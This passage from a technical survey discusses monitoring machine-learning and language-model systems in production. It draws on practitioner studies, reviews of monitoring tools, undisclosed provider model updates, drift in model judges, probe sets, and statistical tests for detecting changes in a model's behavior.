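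The incidents that participants described mostly involved bad data, and data integrity was the main kind of failure in six sessions. One team added a filter to its data processing and noticed only after a few months that the filter had been excluding a quarter of the data. In another case, someone changed the configuration for importing source data, which eventually led to more false positives, and the team spent about two weeks finding the cause. These incidents fit the claim that human errors cause many apparent drifts, although the focus groups can't confirm the 80% figure.

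Participants also counted wrong actions as failures. Companies often pass a model's predictions to rules that determine what to do, and teams in four sessions monitored the resulting decisions. One participant estimated that his organization had about 100 times as many rules as models. Another said a technically valid change to a rule could lead to the wrong action. The model's accuracy would not change, so an engineer who measured only accuracy would miss the problem.

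*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, 70% of whom had encountered problems with a system in production. When the researchers asked them to describe these problems in their own words, 38% of the answers concerned the model's performance, and about as many concerned either slow responses (25%) or infrastructure (14%). Security and privacy accounted for 11%, fairness for 8%, unreliable or inconsistent behavior for 3% and accessibility for 1%.

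The answers differed when participants chose their monitoring priorities from a list. Model performance received 12% of the choices and response time 11%, but safety received 9%, and fairness, privacy and security 8% each. A list can remind people of concerns they wouldn't have mentioned, or encourage them to choose what sounds responsible. Still, the choices suggest that practitioners care about more kinds of failure than they monitor, since few reported monitoring fairness or similar concerns.

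People who monitored their systems were also more likely to report problems. Of all participants, 58% monitored and had encountered problems, and 19% monitored but had not. That means about three quarters of those who monitored had encountered problems, compared with just under half of those who didn't. Monitoring could explain this difference by revealing silent failures, but some people may have started monitoring because something had gone wrong. The group that didn't monitor was also small, with only about 20 participants.

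The survey isn't representative of the industry. Most participants lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States, and the researchers recruited 28 of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Monitoring may also be less common than the survey suggests. While 77% of participants said they monitored their systems, Naveed and colleagues cite a survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues in which most production models were not monitored. Both results could be true, since the first counts people and the second counts models, so an engineer who monitors one model out of ten would still be part of the 77%.

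These studies describe what practitioners monitor but don't connect it with what they have read, so none shows that books shaped their thinking. The link between the teaching and engineers' beliefs is an inference from the texts and from common practice. A simpler explanation for much of the practice is that predictions are already in the company's database, while outcomes may take months to arrive or never become visible. A better test would ask engineering students to identify failures in a set of incident reports before and after a course.

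### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue sets in when engineers receive so many unimportant alerts that they stop taking alerts seriously. Chance alone can cause it. The monitor described earlier, with 200 features and no correction for multiple tests, would send about ten false alerts a day. Investigating them for half an hour each would take about five hours a day.

In the focus groups, however, many unimportant alerts came from real changes. One participant said it isn't hard to see when a metric moves, but metrics "naturally go up or down".

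Engineers often have to ask someone else whether a change matters. Business analysts may know about a campaign or a supply problem, and another team may own the table that a feature comes from. In one session, participants wanted data quality checks wherever data pass between parts of the system, so they could see where a problem began. But teams in two sessions said that extensive monitoring produced many false positives, which made the important changes harder to find.

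Some teams ended up depending on complaints. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said one participant, whose colleagues told the team whenever they saw an unexpected output. Other participants mentioned angry phone calls. People can recognize failures that nobody thought to define in advance, but only after those failures reach them and only if they look wrong.

One team reduced false alarms by treating a shift as important only if several measures changed together, such as the share of missing values in a feature and the distribution of predictions. But this rule would ignore a bug that replaced missing values with plausible ones, unless another measure also changed.

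Engineers can also cause a real failure by treating a harmless change as one. One participant described a temporary event that affected the training data. The company retrained the model, which adapted to the event, and its performance fell when the event ended.

Other practitioners reported similar frustrations in the 2025 survey, where 31 people answered an open question about the challenges of monitoring. Extra work and cost, a category that included alert fatigue from false alarms, made up 40% of the problems they described. One person had struggled with accurate drift detection, noisy alerts and dashboards that could become overwhelming. Only a third of the participants answered the question, so the survey can't show how common alert fatigue is.

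Naveed and colleagues also summarize two earlier interview studies. Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine learning engineers, who described maintaining deployed models as repetitive, manual teamwork. Their three main monitoring challenges were tracking data quality and investigating alerts, fixing bugs in complex pipelines, and debugging rare errors. Shergadwala and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners, who found drift detection unreliable and wanted meaningful alerts that didn't overload them.

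Engineers also have to fix the problems they detect. In the survey, 44% of participants said finding and fixing a problem took one or two days, and about 40% said at least three. Engineers who spend much of that time ruling out harmless changes have less time for the failures that matter.

### How well the tools have been tested

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 sources on monitoring. They included 37 academic publications and 57 items of gray literature, such as tool websites and preprints. Of these sources, 78 present a monitoring method or tool, and the rest report on practitioners' experiences. The table shows how the 78 were evaluated:

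| Evaluation | Academic | Gray literature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Existing datasets or user studies | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

Fewer than one in eight sources evaluated their method in live production. A third of the academic sources did, but only one of the 54 gray sources did, so the low total reflects vendors' websites more than research. A tool without such an evaluation may still work, but a buyer has to rely on the vendor's claims or test it.

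Only two of the 94 sources describe monitoring concept drift, while changes in features and predictions are among the most commonly monitored properties. This count overstates the gap between what the books define and what the tools detect. Many sources describe monitoring predictive performance, and a fall in accuracy measured with correct labels can reveal the effects of concept drift even if nobody uses that term. The reviewers also excluded methods tested only on benchmarks or simulations, with no evidence of use by practitioners, which probably removed much of the research on concept drift.

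The review also looked at how many of five system layers each source monitors: data preparation, the model, agent workflows, the computers that run the system, and the application or business that uses it. An agent is a system in which a language model plans steps and uses tools to carry them out. No source monitors all five layers, and only eight monitor four. But a monitor built only for conventional models can cover at most four, because those models have no agent layer.

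This limited coverage makes it harder to find the cause of a failure, the challenge that the most sources reported (31). A drop in sales might come from bad input data, a poor model or a broken checkout page, and an engineer who monitors only the model can't tell which. Few sources directly support tracing faults across the whole system. Many more (18) propose ways to detect and measure drift, although only nine report this as a challenge.

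The pattern is similar for fairness, safety and related concerns. Only four sources cite gaps in monitoring these concerns as a challenge, while 17 address some part of the problem. Naveed and colleagues suggest that the low number may reflect a narrow view of monitoring rather than a solved problem. Practitioners are unlikely to complain about missing alerts for something they don't expect to monitor.

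Tools for generative AI cover more kinds of failure. They can check whether an answer is supported by its source documents, whether it contains harmful content, and whether an agent used its tools correctly. The last check matters because an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action, which an engineer who reads only the answer would miss. Many of these tools use another language model as the judge, but the review found little evidence on how reliably such judges agree with users and experts.

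Most of the information about these tools also comes from vendors. Of the 50 sources that cover generative AI, 33 are tool websites. One vendor claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, and another says it has monitored more than 10 billion predictions. Neither figure shows how many failures the products found or missed.

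## Which assumptions of drift monitoring fail for language models?

Drift monitoring, as the MLOps books teach it, depends on six assumptions: the model stays fixed, reference data are available, each output is one number or category, correct labels eventually arrive, each case is a single input with a single output, and the team can retrain the model. All six can fail for a language model.

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples adds an assistant that uses a language model to answer customers' questions about orders, returns and products. The shop could host a model whose developer has released the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Or it could send each question to a provider such as OpenAI or Google through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. That choice affects three of the assumptions, while the other three depend on what the assistant does.

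| Assumption | The shop hosts the model | The shop calls a provider |
|---|---|---|
| The model stays fixed | Yes, until the shop changes it | The shop can't be sure |
| Reference data are at hand | Past questions, and any data the shop trained it on | Past questions, if the shop may keep them |
| An output is one number or category | Only for tasks such as sorting messages | The same |
| Labels arrive in the end | For some tasks | The same |
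| A case is one input and one output | Not for conversations or agents | The same |
| The team can retrain | Yes, at a price | Usually not, beyond limited customization |

### The model stays fixed

The books' interpretation of prediction drift assumes that the model itself stays the same. Huyen writes in her lecture notes that a change in predictions generally indicates a change in the inputs, assuming "the weights and biases of your model haven't changed".

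Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, a paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, treat this as a break with traditional software testing, which expects the same output every time. It matters less to a drift monitor, which compares distributions instead of single answers. The share of answers of a given kind, y, is:

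P(y) = Σ P(x) × P_v(y|x), summed over every input x

Here v is the version of the system, and P_v(y|x) is the chance that this version gives an answer of kind y to input x. As long as v stays the same, the share of answers of kind y can change only when the inputs do, even if individual answers are random. If v can change too, a change in the share may not come from the inputs.

Suppose the shop's assistant refuses 1% of ordinary questions and 20% of questions about allergies, which make up 10% of the total, so it refuses 2.9% of all questions. If a news story raises the share of allergy questions to 25%, the overall refusal rate rises to 5.75%. It rises by the same amount if the mix of questions doesn't change but the provider updates the model so that it refuses 48.5% of allergy questions. A monitor that tracks only the overall refusal rate can't show whether the questions or the model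 changed. Tracking the refusal rate for each topic would show this in this case, and so would sending the model the same test questions every day.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined whether a customer can at least find out which version is running. They define a silent update as a change to a deployed AI system that materially affects its behavior for users without public disclosure. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API, using 29 questions about versions, change logs, safety evaluations and related practices. These results bear most directly on a fixed model:

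| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives models versioned or dated identifiers | 9 |
| Documents an identifier that customers can pin to one version | 5 |
| Publishes which version each alias currently points to | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested in a safety evaluation | 1, partially |
| Lets an outsider verify that the model served is the one evaluated | 0 |

An alias is a general name, such as "gpt-5", that the provider can point to a newer version of a model. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A shop that wrote this name into its software would have used all ten without changing its code. These updates weren't silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because DeepSeek listed them in its release notes, but a drift monitor doesn't take release notes as input.

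Pinning a dated version solves only part of the problem. OpenAI offers gpt-5-2025-08-07 through its API, but in its GPT-5 safety report it uses the names gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking and doesn't state which dated version it tested. A provider can also change the system around the weights, including the instructions it adds to each request, its safety filters, and the rules that route requests between models.

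The company hosting a model can also affect its output. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't. Together AI serves the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same weights without disclosing their precision. Of the seven hosts in the study, only Together AI published the precision it used.

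The host Replicate offers a better identifier by giving each deployment a content hash, a code computed from the deployed files. Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator can use the hash to check later that the files haven't changed. But customers presumably still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

The study measures disclosure, so it can't show how often providers change a pinned model. One person did the scoring, and the co-author then audited the evidence. A zero means that they found no public way to make a check. That is enough to undermine Huyen's condition for a provider's customers, who may never know that it has failed. Outside researchers may not be able to tell them either, because the terms of six of the nine providers forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it.

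A team that hosts its own model can verify the weights, but a member might still edit the instructions or replace the documents the assistant uses. The simplest remedy is to log the version of every component with each answer. A team that uses a provider's model can do this for the components it controls and record the identifier the API returns.

### Reference data are at hand

A shop that runs its assistant on a provider's model doesn't have the model's training data, which the books usually use as the reference for drift. The training data would be a poor reference anyway, because it is mostly general text, and a large enough sample of customers' questions would differ from it on the first day. The shop needs to know whether customers are asking different questions from the ones it used to test the assistant. It can compare current questions with that test set or with its first month of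 live traffic.

If drift is measured against an early production period in which the assistant answered badly, a low score could just mean that it is still answering badly.

Teams that train their own text models can follow the books more closely because they have the data used to develop the model. *Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (2023) describes a method that compares this data with production text. The software converts each text into numbers, shuffles the data into small batches, and computes MMD, the distance measure for whole rows, between batches from the two sources. It resamples to get a range of MMD values and can report their mean and median.

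*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) used 4.68 million prompts to train 81 models, then tested them in 192 settings where the prompts came from a different time, group of users or region. Even moderate shifts came with an average performance drop of 73%. This strongly supports monitoring inputs when a team trains a model for a narrow group of users. A general-purpose model from a provider has probably learned from a much wider range of prompts, so the same shift might harm it far less.

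Privacy rules can also prevent a company from keeping or reading its users' questions. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) presents a method that replaces each question with a structured description. For the shop, the description might record the topic, the language and whether the customer mentioned an order. Software compares the distribution of these descriptions with a reference. It then uses the descriptions to generate artificial questions resembling current traffic, which can update an out-of-date test set.

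The system runs in a service with hundreds of millions of users. Its developers report an alignment score of about 0.9, and a language model couldn't reliably distinguish the artificial questions from human ones. The descriptions also carried some information about user satisfaction, but the developers have not yet related them to the quality of live answers. The monitor also can't detect a change that the descriptions leave out.

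### Each output is one number or category

PSI and the books' other statistics for predictions still work if the shop's language model only sorts messages into "refund", "delivery" and "other". If the model writes a paragraph of advice instead, the text first has to be converted into one or more numbers, and the monitor can detect only changes that affect those numbers.

An **embedding** is a list of numbers, often hundreds, that represents a text. A separate model produces the embeddings, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. The simplest drift score is the distance between the average embeddings of two periods. An engineer can also run a KS test on each number in the list or compare whole embeddings with MMD.

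*Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) compared three ways of representing text. Embeddings from the language model BERT worked best, and TF-IDF, which uses weighted word counts, worked worst. KS tests and MMD both detected drift at every level tested, but MMD also signaled drift in one setup where there was none.

The researchers prefer the KS test partly because its p-values were higher when nothing had drifted. This is weak evidence, because higher p-values aren't better: without drift, a well-calibrated test's p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

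An engineer also learns little from the score about what changed. *DetAIL* (2022) presents a tool that identifies the parts of a text responsible for the drift and compares the syntax of new and old texts. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which drift detectors worked better on shorter embeddings.

Whether a distance is informative about accuracy depends on the embedding used to compute it. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) found that embeddings from inside the fine-tuned model were best at ranking individual examples by how well the model would handle them. Only a team with access to the model's internals can compute these. Measures of vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning need only the text. They ranked individual examples less well but predicted overall accuracy on a new kind of text much better. A provider's customer therefore isn't necessarily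 at a disadvantage, although it needs some labeled examples to learn how a given distance relates to accuracy.

All of these studies measured drift in the text a model receives. Applying the same methods to its answers raises another difficulty, because the embeddings may not show whether the facts in an answer have changed. "You have 30 days to return it" and "You have 90 days to return it" will probably have very similar embeddings, even though the wrong answer could cost the shop money. If the assistant begins every answer with a new greeting, all the embeddings may move while the advice stays the same.

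An engineer can also train **a classifier to tell old answers from current ones** by their embeddings. If only 1% of current answers are of a recognizable new kind, the best possible classifier is right 50.5% of the time, and the engineer needs about 38,000 test cases for a statistically significant result. Reading the answers that the classifier scores as most likely to be new could reveal the change much sooner.

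**Simple measures** include an answer's length, its language, whether it follows a required format, and whether it is a refusal. They take little computation, and an engineer can immediately understand a change in them. The shop would need about 3,800 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 3%.

These measures can become inaccurate when the wording changes. If the software counts answers containing "I can't help with that", and an updated model says "That's outside what I can do" instead, the measured refusal rate falls although the assistant refuses as often as before. The measures can also miss wrong answers, because an answer that gives the wrong return period can still have the right length, language and format.

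### Labels arrive in the end

MLOps books use drift scores as a substitute for measuring accuracy until labels arrive. A shop that predicts whether customers will pay their bills eventually learns who paid, and can then check its predictions. When the shop's language-model assistant explains how to clean a coat, usually no later event shows whether the answer was right. Many different answers would also be acceptable, so there is no single correct one to compare with.

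Some tasks still produce labels. A programmer can run code that a model wrote, and the shop can compare a quoted price with its database. Customers also complain or ask the same question again, but only if they notice a problem. A customer who believes the wrong return period won't complain until the shop refuses the return.

The shop can pay people to grade a sample of answers against written criteria. To grade more answers, it can use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output, and plot the average score over time. The plot looks like an accuracy chart, but the scores depend on the judge as well as the assistant.

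Suppose the judge flags 80% of bad answers and mistakenly flags 5% of good ones. If 4% of answers are bad, it flags 3.2% + 4.8% = 8% of all answers. If the share of bad answers doubles to 8%, the judge flags 11%. It also flags 11% if the assistant stays the same and an update to the judge raises its rate of mistaken flags from 5% to about 8%.

Updates can change a judge much more than this. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared how successive versions of judges from three model families scored the same research proposals, whose defects human reviewers had verified. After the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, other proposals replaced 59% of those in the top 30%, and the new version gave 93% of all proposals the same score.

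With 100 proposals, this means about 18 of the top 30 changed. Two unrelated selections of 30 would differ by 21 on average. If 93 proposals share a score, at most seven can rank above them, so at least 23 of the 30 places go to tied proposals. An engineer can't fix this by moving the pass mark, because the 93 would all pass or all fail. The paper also disputes the common explanation that newer judges are simply stricter.

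To find out whether the judge has changed, a team can use an anchor set, as *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes. The team collects a fixed set of items before monitoring starts, has people label them, and records how closely the judge agrees with those labels. The judge then scores the same items again at intervals. A change in the assistant can't affect them, because they contain old answers. The shop could read the results like this:

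| Scores for live answers | Scores for anchor items | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Steady | The assistant or the customers' questions changed |
| Fall | Fall | The judge changed, and the assistant may have changed too |
| Steady | Fall | The judge became harsher, which may hide an improvement in live answers |

Anchors are a good test of whether the judge has changed, but a judge can also become less reliable without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift: a fixed judge agrees less with the intended human standard as the cases it scores change. Suppose the shop starts selling medicines. The judge may score answers about clothes as well as before but miss dangerous advice about doses. The anchor items are all about clothes, so their scores won't change. The shop also needs people to label some recent answers.

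Zhang and colleagues tested their combination of human and model-made labels on a small language model that answered questions. From step 200, they added harder questions that the model couldn't answer correctly. Their method raised the alarm sooner on average than the alternative without model-made labels, and more capable labeling models gave tighter estimates of the error. The method is useful when human labels are scarce, but the experiment used questions with answers that people could check, and it didn't include a change in the monitored model or the labeling model.

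### Each case is one input and one output

A conventional drift monitor treats every request as a separate row, but in a conversation, what a customer writes next depends on the assistant's last answer. If an update makes the assistant vaguer, customers will ask more follow-up questions, and an input monitor will detect drift. The engineer may conclude that customers have changed, when the update caused the drift. Monitoring only the first message of each conversation largely avoids this problem, because the customer writes it before seeing an answer.

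Many assistants also retrieve documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Suppose the shop's assistant finds the right document 90% of the time. It answers correctly in 95% of those cases and in 20% of the others, so 87.5% of its answers are correct. If a fault in the search cuts that 90% to 80%, accuracy falls to 80%. Accuracy would also fall to 80% if the search stayed the same but the model answered correctly only 86.7% of the time when it had the right document. The first problem requires fixing the search, and the second requires changing the model or its instructions.

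Badagi and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating retrieval and generation separately. As they point out, even a correct answer doesn't show that the search worked.

Small drops in reliability compound when an agent takes many steps. An agent that needs 20 steps to complete a task and can't recover from a mistake will complete 82% of its tasks if each step succeeds 99% of the time, but only 67% if each step succeeds 98% of the time. A check on individual steps would show a drop of one percentage point, while customers would see the completion rate fall by 15 points.

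An agent can also loop or make unnecessary tool calls without this showing in its final answer, as Naveed and colleagues note. Badagi and colleagues warn that an agent that reached a correct answer through faulty steps may fail next time. Engineers usually replace the row of data with a trace, which records every step, including the documents retrieved, the tools used and the results. They can compute ordinary statistics from traces, such as the number of steps per task or the share of tool calls that fail, to see where behavior has changed.

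### The team can retrain

In the books, the monitoring process usually ends with retraining, but a provider's customer can't retrain the underlying model. Some providers offer fine-tuning, which adjusts a model using the customer's examples, but the customer can more easily change the assistant's instructions, the documents it retrieves, or the model it calls.

This can be an advantage. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, which is concept drift. A conventional model would need new labeled examples, but an assistant that looks up the return policy needs only an updated document. The shop also doesn't need a drift monitor to detect the change, since it made the change itself.

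Changing the instructions is riskier. *PromptOps* warns that a revision that fixes known failures can break cases the model used to handle well. Suppose a new instruction fixes 30 of 50 known failures but breaks 2% of 5,000 answers that were fine. A test on only the known failures would show that 60% were fixed, but in production the change would remove 30 bad answers and add 100. The team therefore has to retest the cases that already worked as well as the known failures.

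A customer can return to an earlier model version only while a provider still offers it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Cohere retired one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept serving it for another 11 months. Switching hosts may therefore give a customer more time, but pinning a version only postpones the change.

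A team that hosts its own model can keep the old weights as long as it likes. It can also retrain, but first it has to decide what a good answer is and collect examples, because it seldom gets labels automatically.

### How newer books revise the teaching

Books about language model applications give less prominence to drift and more to evaluation. *Designing Machine Learning Systems* (Huyen) has a chapter on distribution shifts and monitoring. The publisher's description of *AI Engineering* (Huyen, 2024) emphasizes that anyone can now build on a model offered as a service. O'Reilly's table of contents for that book lists "Monitoring and Observability" near the middle of chapter 10, after adding context, guardrails, routing between models, caching and agents. The rest of the chapter covers user feedback, including its limitations and how to extract it from conversations.

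None of the headings in that chapter mentions data drift or concept drift. Chapter 3 covers evaluation and has a section on using AI as a judge, including its limitations. Headings show only what a book emphasizes, but this emphasis suits a reader who can't see the training data and has no single correct answer to wait for.

*LLMOps* (Aryan, 2025) explains in Chapter 2 why MLOps needs a new framework for large language models. Chapter 3 covers monitoring an application's performance and asks what a team can control in it. Aryan opens Chapter 2 by defining the work as monitoring, evaluating and optimizing a model as well as deploying it. Her examples of new challenges include storing and adapting prompts, monitoring how users interact with the system, and preventing it from spreading misinformation or releasing personal information from its training data. A drift score for the inputs doesn't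 directly measure any of these challenges.

The publisher's description of Aryan's book is advertising, and its claim that traditional MLOps "completely falls apart" with generative AI and that monitoring breaks is too sweeping. A language model that sorts messages still returns a category, and a team that hosts the model can still keep it unchanged.

Other books add language models to the older framework. The *LLM Engineer's Handbook* has a full chapter on evaluating language models, but its discussion of monitoring (Labonne, Iusztin and Vesa, *Monitoring*) is in an appendix on MLOps principles. Manning's chapter on monitoring and explainability still divides monitoring into service health and data drift, and uses an object detector and a film recommender as examples. That division is reasonable for those systems, because their owners control the model.

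The monitoring chapter in Manning's *Machine Learning System Design* lists "upstream models" among the possible sources of bad data. A provider's model is upstream of the shop's assistant in much the same way, but it belongs to an outside company, so the shop can't ask colleagues what changed.

Badagi and colleagues, consultants at Thoughtworks, warn of "silent behavioural drift", in which an application can start to fail because a provider has quietly updated the model. None of the standard drift terms covers this case. They say the only reliable defense is to test prompts continuously against a maintained set of cases.

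## How can a change in a language model's own behavior be detected?

Suppose a language model refuses 1% of ordinary requests and 51% of sensitive ones, such as questions about drug doses. If 2% of requests are sensitive, its overall refusal rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 51% = 2%. One month, the overall rate rises to 3%. This may be because users are asking different questions, since the same model would refuse 3% of all requests if the share of sensitive ones doubled to 4%. The model itself could also have changed. With the same mix of requests, the overall rate would reach 3% if refusals of ordinary requests rose from 1% to about 2%.

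The total is the same in both cases, as it was in the earlier example about allergy questions. A team can tell them apart with a probe set, a fixed collection of prompts that it sends to the model repeatedly. Because the prompts stay the same, a change in the users can't affect the result. The last column of this table shows the refusal rate on a probe set drawn at random from the earlier month's requests:

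| | Sensitive requests | Refusals of ordinary requests | Refusals of sensitive requests | Refusals of all live requests | Refusals of probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 1% | 51% | 2% | 2% |
| Users change | 4% | 1% | 51% | 3% | 2% |
| Model changes | 2% | 2% | 51% | 3% | 3% |
| Both change | 4% | 1% | 26% | 2% | 1.5% |

In the last row, users send twice as many sensitive requests, and an update halves the share of them that the model refuses. The live refusal rate stays at 2%, so a monitor that tracks only this rate would miss the change in how the model handles sensitive requests.

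### Repeating the same probes

The team has to record the model's answers before anything goes wrong, because the provider may withdraw the old version. It sends the probes and saves every answer with the settings it used. Later, it sends the same probes with the same settings, scores both sets of answers the same way, and compares the scores probe by probe.

This paired comparison can detect smaller changes than a comparison of two totals. Suppose the model refuses 10 of 1,000 ordinary probes in March and 20 in April. Comparing these totals as two unrelated samples gives a p-value of about 0.07, which isn't significant at the 5% level. But if the April refusals include all 10 from March, then 10 probes switched from an answer to a refusal and none switched back. McNemar's test assumes that if the model hadn't changed, a switch in either direction would be equally likely, so the chance of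 all 10 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

Pairing helps only if the model tends to refuse the same probes each time. If every probe had an independent 1% chance of a refusal, few of the March refusals would recur in April, and the paired test would do no better than the unpaired one. The team can check this by sending the whole set twice on the same day and counting the probes that switch between runs, which shows how much change to expect from chance alone.

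The choice of probes affects the sample size even more. Without pairing answers, a team needs about 2,300 from each period for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 1% to 2%. Suppose the update doubles the odds of a refusal on every request. The model would then refuse a borderline request 33% of the time instead of 20%, and a team that used only such requests would need about 170 answers from each period. Borderline requests make a change easier to detect, but they exaggerate its size. To learn how much an update affects customers, the team also needs a random sample of real requests.

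If the shop's assistant starts answering the probes differently, the cause could be a change in the provider's model, the shop's instructions or the documents the assistant retrieves. To narrow this down, the shop can send one set of probes through the whole assistant and another directly to the model. If only the whole assistant's answers change, the cause is probably the instructions or the documents.

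Regular probing also helps to date a change. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT month by month and found that its scores changed in steps. Its F1 score on a reading comprehension test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI had updated the model. Small changes are harder to interpret. ChatGPT's score on an emotion recognition test rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then fell to 25.10% in September. Without two runs on the same version, nobody can tell whether OpenAI made and then reversed an update or the scores just varied by chance.

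### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early study of this kind compared two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same questions to the March and June versions. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so the study matters mainly as history. Some of the results for GPT-4 were:

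| Measure | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Gives an opinion on a survey question | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Directly answers a sensitive question | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Writes code that passes its tests exactly as returned | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Writes code that passes once extra text is removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Answers a medical licensing question correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
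| Matches the correct answer when using a search tool | 1.2% | 37.8% |

An average can hide many of these changes. On the medical questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.2 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8.2% of its answers could have gone from right to wrong while 4.0% went from wrong to right.

Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to the study's opinion survey changed. As a basic check for noise, the researchers also ran each version twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

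This study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side. It shows how much two versions can differ, which matters to anyone whose software switches from one to the other automatically, but it doesn't show that a dated version changed. Even so, people sometimes cite it as evidence of silent updates. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), for example, write in *Test Before You Deploy* that the fall in working code from 52% to 10% happened without any version change.

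Many readers took the results to mean that GPT-4 had become less capable. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI Snake Oil. A chatbot acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat. Later fine-tuning strongly affects its behavior, so a model can keep a capability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt.

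Their most damaging criticism was that all 500 numbers in the first version of the study were prime. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On this test, the March version would score near 100% and the June version near 0%, even if neither could work out the answer. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared.

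Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, which produced the figures in the table. The June score of 51.1% fits the criticism, since a model that always answers "composite" gets half of a balanced set right. The March score of 84.0% is too high for a model that always answers "prime", but it doesn't prove that the March version could test for primes. About two thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5, so a model that answered "composite" for these and "prime" for everything else would also score about 84%. The researchers read the March version's working for eight numbers and found it mostly sound, with the right conclusion for seven. This is some evidence of a real method, though eight is a small sample.

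The code results support the distinction between capability and behavior. The June version wrote more correct code than the March version, but it put formatting marks around the code although the prompt asked for code only. A person could easily delete the marks, but a program that ran the answers directly would have gone from 52% success to 10%. In their October slides, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) write that they found no evidence of lost capability, but that behavior had changed and slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the same capability. James Zou, one of the study's authors, says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

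A monitoring team needs to detect both kinds of change because either can break its product. It also needs to tell them apart to choose a response. If only the behavior has changed, new instructions may be enough to restore it.

### Comparing whole sets of answers

A probe set detects only changes in what the team scores. If the team counts only refusals, it won't notice that answers have become vaguer. A two-sample test on the text itself can detect a wider range of changes without a score for each one.

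Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test to check whether a company that hosts an open-weight model is serving the published weights. The tester sends the same prompts to the published model and to the company's API, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The tester then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of answers, using the distance measure described in section 2 for whole rows of data. To check whether an API has changed over time, the tester can use the API's earlier answers as the reference sample.

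MMD needs a way to score how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues count the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word). For example, "You have 30 days to return it" and "You have 90 days to return it" match at six of seven words. If the second answer instead begins "Yes, you have 30 days", every word shifts by one position and nothing matches.

Suppose the assistant always gave the first answer last month, and an update makes it say 90 days half of the time. If similarity is the share of words that match, the average similarity is 1 within last month's answers, 13/14 within this month's, and 13/14 between the two months. MMD² is then 1 + 13/14 − 2 × 13/14, or about 0.07. If the update had instead added a harmless "Yes," to half of the answers, MMD² would be 0.5, seven times as large as for the wrong return period.

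The software then shuffles the answers, as in section 2, to see whether chance could explain the score.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of 10 answers of up to 50 tokens per prompt. With these 250 answers from each source, the test detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The alterations were quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which adds a hidden pattern that lets software recognize the text later. The test was much worse at detecting the mildest form of quantization.

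It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples. This worked even when those examples were about code and the prompts were still from Wikipedia. Probes can therefore reveal an update aimed at another task, at least if the update changes the model's wording in general.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the published weights at a 1% significance level. Perplexity's versions failed every test, and its answers for one Llama model were about as far from the published version's as those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and all of its services passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and state that none of the companies knew about the study before it appeared.

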